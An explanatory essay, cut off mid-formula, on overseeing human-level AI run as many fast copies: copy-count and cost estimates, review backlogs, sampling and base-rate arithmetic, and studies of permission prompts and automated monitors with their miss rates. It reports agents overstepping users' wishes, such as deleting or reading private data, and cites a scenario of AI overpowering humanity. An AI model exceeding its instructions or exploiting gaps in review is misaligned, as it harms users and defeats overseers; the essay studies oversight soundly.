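# Overseeing human-level AI that runs in many copies and at high speed

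## What parity-level AI is and what oversight has to do

A parity-level AI is about as good at a given task as a competent professional. Supervising one such system resembles supervising an employee. The problem changes when a company runs thousands of copies at once and each works faster than a person, even if no copy does anything a person could not have done or checked. This change occurs in fraud, influence operations, the search for software vulnerabilities and automated research.

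An overseer is the person, team or system whose job is to notice and correct what an AI does wrong. Much writing on AI control starts from the worry that the AI will understand more than its overseer. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. Assuming parity deliberately sets aside this gap in understanding, so any remaining problems must have other causes.

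### Models, copies and agents

A trained AI model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights at great expense, and they then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto its computers and feeds in text. It can do this on one machine or on thousands at the same time, and each running instance is a copy. Copies of a model have exactly the same weights and differ only in the instructions, documents and conversation each is processing.

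An operator can copy an AI system's memory along with its code, and can start, halt and resume copies as demand changes. People can't be duplicated this way, and training a second accountant takes about as long as training the first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. The number of copies an operator can run depends on hardware and price, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) already referred to replication "by the millions".

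An agent is a copy that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Turning a chatbot into an agent is easier than it might seem. GPT-4 was not an autonomous system, but Bengio and colleagues recount that people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. An assistant that explains invoices and an agent that pays them may have the same weights, but a person can catch the assistant's mistake before acting on it, whereas the agent's mistaken payment has already been made.

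### Parity at one task says little about the next

The usual term, "human-level AI", is a poor one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much to serve as a standard, and that nobody has agreed on which tasks count or how to combine them. Genewein and colleagues use a looser definition, a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and point out that the first such system will already be superhuman on many of them. An AI equal to a person at everything will probably never exist, because its strongest abilities will be far beyond human level by the time its weakest one reaches it.

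Defining parity task by task avoids this. It also compares the AI with a practitioner instead of the median human, who cannot reconcile a ledger or review a software patch. The benchmark *GDPval* (2025) makes such comparisons across 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, using tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Its main score is how often the AI's work beats the expert's, so parity at these tasks, though not at the jobs they come from, is a win rate of about half. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

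The words "at a given task" matter because an AI system's ability at one task is a weaker guide to its ability at others than a person's is. An employer who sees neat bookkeeping can guess that the same person will manage a spreadsheet. With AI the guess often fails, and Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a simple model of why. The model places all tasks along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is zero at those points and largest midway across a gap. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of two metres and eight metres, where long spans sag. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres.

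If the known points fall at random, the effect is larger still, and the gap around a randomly drawn task is on average twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer ones. Better models therefore fail less often, but no more evenly. This is a stylised model, not a measurement, but Gans points to a field experiment with management consultants in which AI help improved results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that the failures differ in kind from human ones, which leaves people's intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over between tasks "dramatically off the mark". An overseer who has seen an AI handle invoices well for a month therefore has only weak evidence about how it will handle expense claims.

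A capability gap is a difference in ability at a task, in either direction, between an AI system and the person or system overseeing it. Parity does not rule out a gap, because parity compares the AI with a practitioner, while a gap compares it with its overseer. If a manager who cannot code oversees a parity-level AI programmer, there is a gap in the AI's favour. To isolate the effects of the number of copies and their speed, one has to assume that the overseer is skilled at the task.

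Real systems in December 2026 fall on both sides of parity. The best models surpass most experts in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and helped with long-open problems. Models are weaker at office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models their research group's regular tasks, and the leading models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for employees. Performance on freelance projects is somewhere in between. The best agent at first completed 2.5% of them as well as a paid professional, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rapid rise since. Parity is therefore a baseline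 for argument, but it also fairly describes how AI performs on much of the routine work that companies now give it.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could outdo a human mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when more are added or they are organised better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. Katja Grace, in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, compares these to a baker getting better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

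Parity-level AI does work as good as a human professional's, and only its speed and the number of copies vary. Bostrom's terms describe extremes, but far more modest cases can trouble an overseer. Ten thousand copies working through separate piles of paperwork can produce more than a reviewer can check, even though they aren't a collective superintelligence and may never communicate with each other.

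Running an AI faster and running more copies of it are interchangeable only for some jobs. Grace notes that extra minds help only with work that splits into parallel parts, and that they lose some effort to communication. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. For an overseer, more copies mean more work to review, while a faster copy leaves less time before its next action, and either problem could occur without the other.

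Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is the best-known argument that holds AI quality fixed at human level. Karnofsky supposes AI systems with "similar capabilities to humans" and asks what they could do through numbers and resources alone, up to overpowering humanity. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* instead describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of instances and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. That may well be the more accurate forecast. But when quality, numbers and speed all increase at once, it is hard to tell which of them causes a given danger, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

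Running an AI faster or in more copies may also improve the quality of its work. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, and a copy with a hundred times as long to think about a problem may produce better work. In practice, overseers can judge parity by the output. If the work is better than a professional would have produced, the system is no longer at parity on that task, and its overseer has to deal with a capability gap as well as speed and numbers.

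### The four steps of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence its behavior or effects. A team can share the job, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) observes, and software can do parts of it. Whoever oversees the system has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide what to do, and then stop the system or repair the damage.

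This breakdown goes back at least to 2000, when *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) sorted the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The European Union's AI Act follows almost the same order in its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

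To notice problems, an overseer needs to pay attention, with a record of what the system did and enough time to review all of it or a fair sample. People are bad at staying attentive when little happens. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

To understand what they have noticed, overseers need knowledge of the task and the system, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. They need only enough to recognise the risk and a way of reducing it. A capability gap can prevent this understanding, because an overseer who cannot follow the work cannot tell a good result from a bad one, however long they look. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, can also prevent it, even in overseers who could have followed the work.

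To make decisions, an overseer needs authority and the will to use it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "fitting intentions" to mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. The overseer's organisation may have other priorities. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose out to competitors that already have.

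The last step needs a control that works. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power and rule out "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button. The same requirement should cover timing, because a working button pressed after a payment has cleared stops only later payments. Undoing the damage then depends on how many payments have gone out and whether anyone can get the money back.

### Three clerks

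Suppose a human clerk checks suppliers' invoices and releases the payments. The clerk handles 100 invoices a day and gets one wrong. A supervisor who knows the work thoroughly checks ten of each day's invoices, chosen at random. Over ten days the clerk makes ten mistakes, and the supervisor catches one on average. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

A single AI clerk that is as accurate as a human clerk, and assumed for now to be equally slow, is about as hard to oversee. The supervisor has the same amount of work to check and about as many errors to catch. The errors may be stranger, and so somewhat harder to understand for a supervisor who learned from people where clerks tend to make mistakes. The AI is easier to stop, because an operator can halt a copy and resume it later with nothing lost.

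Ten thousand copies of that AI clerk handle a million invoices a day and get ten thousand wrong. The supervisor still checks ten a day and catches about one mistake every ten days, so the job looks the same to the supervisor. But the number of mistakes missed in those ten days has risen from nine to 99,999. Checking one invoice in ten, as before, would now take ten thousand supervisors. Checking ten a day still gives as good an estimate of the error rate as it did with one clerk, but it now catches almost none of the errors.

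Noticing errors is the step that fails when one AI clerk becomes ten thousand. The supervisor can still understand any single invoice as easily as before, and deciding what to do about it is no harder. Halting the whole system, however, now means giving up the work of ten thousand clerks, so a manager may hesitate to do it. One switch may still be enough to stop everything, but repair grows with the number of copies, because someone has to trace and recover every bad payment that went out before the shutdown. A cleverer supervisor, or a tool that explains the AI's reasoning, would improve understanding, which was already working, and not noticing.

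Ten thousand copies of one model are harder to oversee than ten thousand human clerks, even if both groups make ten thousand mistakes a day. The copies produce more actions than their overseers can check properly, so most errors go unseen, whereas a firm would have hired more supervisors as it hired more clerks. A fast copy can also take many more actions than a person between its first bad one and the moment someone stops it. And because all the copies have the same weights, an invoice that fools one will tend to fool the rest, so mistakes that human clerks would have made in different places happen at the same time.

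## How many copies can run, how fast and at what cost

The figure of ten thousand clerks was invented. Estimates of how many workers' worth of AI one company could run range from about 20,000 to several hundred million. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much computing one person's work takes.

### Karnofsky's 300 million

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so anyone with enough computing to train a human-level AI has enough to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a guide to how much computing AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions) and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ FLOP for every second it ran. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds,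 or about 300 million years of running time. The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, a workforce about 6% as large as the world's working-age population.

The result depends on the accuracy of those two inputs. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run a copy was ten times higher, which alone would cut the result to 30 million copies. A smaller training run would also reduce it. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company's training run up to March 2027 would use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With only that input changed, Karnofsky's formula gives about 6 million copies.

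### Counting tokens

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) published a later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated how much human work OpenAI's hardware could do on tasks that GPT-5, then the company's newest model, could already manage. They counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which are each about three-quarters of an English word.

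OpenAI's daily output has been estimated in two ways. The first uses computing power. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. That is enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second uses usage figures. ChatGPT handled some 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added a quarter as many tokens again. The total is 20 trillion tokens a day, near the lower end of the first range. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

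A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, assuming a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, suggest that it often accomplishes less. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, whereas a person thinks about 30,000 in that time. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

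The interval is so wide partly because the number of tokens an AI needs to do a given amount of human work depends on the task. For example, if human thought is also counted in tokens, GPT-5 uses far fewer than a human translator to translate a text, but it may use many times more than a programmer to fix a bug.

Dividing the same hardware's computing power by that of a brain gives a much smaller workforce. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 10²⁰ a second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains if each performs 10¹⁵ a second. Epoch AI describes the gap between the two methods as 500-fold, but its figures imply about 70. Part of the gap comes from how working hours are counted. The brain method assumes that each worker runs around the clock, so counting in eight-hour days would triple the answer to about 350,000. The remaining twentyfold gap exists because GPT-5, on tasks it can manage, seems to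 do a day's work with much less arithmetic than a brain performs in a working day. The token method is the better guide for parity-level AI because it measures what a real system uses to finish a task.

### What the hardware of 2026 could run

OpenAI has far more hardware now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing that year to serve users. Half of that total is 1.8 times the 480,000 behind the earlier estimate, so the same method would now give nearly 13 million workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's computing power would grow about fourfold during 2026, raising the figure to around 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation assumes that newer models cost as much to run as GPT-5 did and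 use as many tokens per task, and either could have changed a lot.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If all of them ran GPT-5, they could do the work of about 290 million people, which is close to Karnofsky's number. But no single company has anywhere near all of these chips. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the chips in operation.

Other assumptions give much lower totals. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post from March, estimates a worldwide total of 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes that each one writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens per second for 160 hours. One of its methods also starts from what customers pay for AI services rather than from the number of chips.

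The number of copies that can run also depends on how much input each one has to process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Nvidia's newest chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, all running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. Together the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000, as in a long session by a coding agent. Output falls because the model has to process all the input before it starts to reply, then use it again for each new token. At METR's rates, 500 million tokens a second would support between 5 million and 54 million workers, and 20 billion would support forty times as many.

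Companies do not yet use AI on this scale for their own work. OpenAI is probably among the heaviest users, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

### When a single task costs thousands of dollars

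The cost of running OpenAI's o3 led critics to doubt that there would be so many human-level copies. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles at a modest setting and 87.5% at a much more expensive one, which critics estimated cost about $3,000 per task. They argued that if the first human-level systems cost that much to use, nobody could run hundreds of millions of copies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which would buy about 46,000 tasks a day at $3,000 each.

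In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many AI experts a company could run. Suppose the company has $15 million an hour to spend on computing, a top human expert costs $300 an hour, and an equally good AI at first costs ten times as much. The company could then run 5,000 AI experts at once. Because they work around the clock, they put in about four times as many hours as human staff, so they would be equivalent to about 20,000 people. If the AI instead cost a tenth as much as the human expert, the same budget would pay for the equivalent of about 2 million people.

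For tasks that AI can already do, the lower price is more accurate. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Once some model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of that ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that it falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. The paper responds to Toby Ord's argument that long chains of reasoning impose a lasting cost because users pay for them with every task. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total cost fell to about a third. If costs fell tenfold each year, the fastest rate in the estimate, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later.

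Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely with the test. Epoch AI earlier found declines by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving mathematics problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one benchmark and 3.2 on another. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings. Much of the decline comes from training small models to imitate large ones, which tends to produce models that do better on benchmarks than in messier work.

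*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship models showed no clear decline, because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as others on average. The average price customers pay has fallen, partly because they have switched to cheaper models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token on its service, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies, fell 84% between early January and late November, while the share of tokens going to cheaper open models more than doubled.

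The cost objection is therefore strongest just after AI first matches humans at a task, when only the most expensive models and settings can do it. Greenblatt thought this period might last three months or less. It could last longer if chips run short. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, which would push up the price of the largest models. Even so, if a few hundred expensive copies can do a task this year, many thousands of cheap copies may well be able to do it soon after.

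### How fast one copy works

Copies are cheap partly because they can share the work of reading the weights. To write a token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, and one fetch can serve hundreds of conversations at once. Estimates of the number of copies count each conversation as a copy. In an example from Epoch AI, a rack of 72 chips would in theory take 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user and only 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 870 users, though real racks are slower. Beyond 870 users, adding more slows everyone down without increasing the rack's total output.

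An operator can make each copy faster by running fewer of them, but this reduces their total output. Dean compares two ways of using 1,000 of the specialised chips that a leading company might have in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The copies in the second group are 30 times faster, but together they write only about a fifteenth as much. Dean expects companies to choose a balance between these extremes, with about 300,000 copies in early 2027 working at 20 times the speed of human thought.

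That is within the range of 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei gives for powerful AI, but today's models reach that range only in some activities. In May 2026 the leading models wrote roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second, so the models wrote roughly four to seven times faster than a person thinks. The difference is much larger in reading, because a model processes the tokens of a document in parallel, while people read about 240 words a minute.

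A copy that writes quickly may still be slow to finish a job. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, writing that many would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. Some of those tokens may have been text the model only read, which is faster than writing, but a single copy could plausibly have taken longer than the person. Newer models that reason more briefly finish sooner and cost less.

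Agents also lose time waiting. Amodei notes that the physical world and other software can slow them down. However fast an agent reads, it has to wait three hours for the result of a three-hour experiment. On OpenRouter, agents used a tool in 80% of their requests in October 2026, and the median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for people. Agents' conversations averaged 112 turns, which would take about a quarter of an hour at that pace. An hour's wait for someone to answer a question would make such a conversation five times as long. Such delays are common in longer work. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

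### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Extra copies help only with work that splits into parallel parts, and Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of the job consists of steps that must follow one another, *N* copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

Suppose a software project would take one copy 100 hours. Five of those hours are work that has to be done in order, such as settling the design at the start and testing the finished program at the end, and the other 95 can be split evenly among any number of copies. Ten copies would finish in 14.5 hours. A thousand would finish in 5.1 hours, about 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million would save less than six minutes more.

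Coordination slows the project further. If each copy added one minute of coordination, a thousand copies would add nearly 17 hours, and the project would take about 22 hours. It would finish fastest with around 75 copies, in seven and a half hours.

Making each copy faster shortens all of its own work, including steps that have to happen in order, so it can help where adding copies can't. But it doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment. For this reason, Dean expects a leading company in late 2027 to use only 6% of its computing to run AI researchers and 35% to run experiments. If the company ran more AI researchers, it wouldn't have enough computing for the experiments they wanted to do.

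Paying invoices has hardly any steps of this kind. No invoice has to wait for another, so ten thousand copies can pay ten thousand times as many, except where a step needs a person. If the five hours in the software project were spent on human review, the review would take up a third of the total time with ten copies and 98% of it with a thousand. A manager who wanted the project done faster would then gain little by adding copies and a lot by cutting the review.

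## Why human review fails as volume grows

Managers are tempted to cut the review because people can check only so much in an hour. Review capacity is the number of actions or outputs that overseers can check properly in a given time, and volume is the number that the AI produces in that time. When volume exceeds review capacity, as it did with the ten thousand AI clerks, some actions or outputs go unchecked or have to wait.

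### Backlogs

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each requests human approval 20 times an hour, for a total of 10,000 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request can clear 60 an hour, so the company needs 167 reviewers to keep up. If it has only 100, they clear 6,000 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 4,000 an hour, or 32,000 over an eight-hour day. It keeps growing for as long as requests arrive faster than reviewers can clear them.

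Having just enough reviewers is barely better. A team of 167 can clear 10,020 requests an hour, only 20 more than arrive. If everyone took a ten-minute break at the same time, nearly 1,700 requests would pile up, and the team would need more than 80 hours to clear them.

A queue for human review is safe as long as the agents wait for an answer, though the company loses some of the speed it paid for. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the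 delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person.

Keeping agents busy may not matter. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's researchers never discuss whether it is important to the business. A firm pays no salary to an idle agent, so it could let its agents wait.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will come under pressure to use work that nobody has checked, and that hidden risks will build up as a result. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result stays high because experts are scarce and some mistakes take a long time to show. This prediction is theoretical, but Anthropic's staff have already started to replace some reading with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor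 their agents.

### The cost of checking

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how verification cost, the time or money it takes to check one output, compares with the cost of producing that output. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one reviewer can keep up with ten human-level copies working at human speed. If the copies work at 20 times human speed, the reviewer can't keep up with even one copy.

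*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, models someone who has a fixed budget and checks every result. When checking costs far more than producing, the amount of checking they can afford sets the pace of discovery. Suppose an AI system produces a result for $1 and an expert charges $50 to check it. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 196 checked results. Making production free would raise that number to only 200, but halving the expert's fee would raise it to 384.

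Checking takes a lot of effort when a bad output looks just like a good one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that AI-written scientific work is plausible by default, so a reader has to work through the reasoning to find out whether it is reliable. Every later reader who wants to be sure has to do this again. The sender may have put almost no effort into a weak piece of work, but the recipient still has to check it, as the maintainers of the software tool curl found when they received large numbers of AI-written bug reports.

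In software, reviewers may also have to check the same work several times. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers found agents' code slower to review than their own because they understood it less well. When they asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the program. A program that needs three corrections could therefore need four full reviews.

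High volume does much less harm where checking takes little effort. An ordinary computer program can compare a million invoices with the matching orders and delivery notes, and another can check formal mathematical proofs, however many arrive. But such checks catch only the errors they are designed to catch. An invoice may match a forged order, and code can pass its tests and still be broken. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed nonetheless took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

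### What a sample can find

Overseers who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose they check a share *p* of all actions, and the AI takes *k* bad ones. Each bad action escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*. If the bad actions are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including a bad action if there is only one, about a 10% chance of including at least one if there are ten, and a 95% chance if there are 300. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, overseers would need to check 26% of all actions.

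Sampling is good at finding errors that recur. If an AI clerk keeps misreading one supplier's invoices, a case will eventually turn up in the sample, and the overseer can fix the cause and look for the others. With a 1% sample, an average of 99 bad actions will happen before a reviewer sees one. A company can tolerate that if the errors are small, recoverable overpayments, but it may not survive the deletion of its only customer database. That deletion can happen only once, and a reviewer who samples finished work will see it too late even if it is in the sample.

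The formula is also too optimistic when bad actions come in clusters. If all 300 bad actions took place in one session, an overseer who reads a 1% sample of whole sessions has a 1% chance of finding any of them.

One improvement is to check every action of the most dangerous kinds and sample the rest. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent). It judged that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones, which would take 133 hours to check at a minute each. Checking all million would take almost 17,000 hours. But people would have to look through all million to find those 8,000, so software has to select them.

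### Rare harms and false alarms

When harmful actions are very rare, most alarms from software that monitors for them are false, even if the software is accurate (the base rate problem). Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, ten of which are harmful, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor then raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten harmful actions, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, and reviewing every alarm for a minute takes about 167 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than one harmless action in 100,000.

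Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a monitor in actual use. In auto mode, a separate AI check reviews potentially risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The harmless actions came from a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's internal use. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 harmful actions, all real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted.

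At those rates, the million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms and eight real ones. Anthropic avoids sending most of these alarms to a person. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user must step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the agent can usually respond to a false alarm by trying again without taking any of the user's time.

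### What 1,053 testers approved

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise bad actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this. By default, Claude Code had asked users to approve commands one at a time. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

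Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review after auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Tiredness may explain that decline, but it can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands near the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 or more prompts may have included more people who clicked through quickly.

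The study supported Anthropic's business decision to make auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and Anthropic published it when announcing that change. The testers also weren't working in their own codebases, and people may be more careful with their own files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads.

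Anthropic's data on real users are consistent with the experiment but are weak evidence on their own. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users' 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work is more informative. A plan describes the whole job, and users know what they want from it. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the rejections suggest that people read some requests and make a decision about them.

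Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users deal with frequent permission prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, since approving each action could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide sensibly.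 For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

People review much better when they get only a few clear requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assistant's instructions.

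That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, though the tests were very different. Yan's participants understood what they were approving and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which contained something questionable. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't help by itself. Yan let another group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly set their rules to "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the second group separately, but the result suggests that fatigue is only one reason people approve things they shouldn't.

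### When asking more often makes review worse

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. If reviewers tire, each unnecessary request makes them less likely to catch the next dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how this could affect an automated guard that lets some actions through and refers others to a person.

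In the simulation, the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of actions they have already reviewed:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

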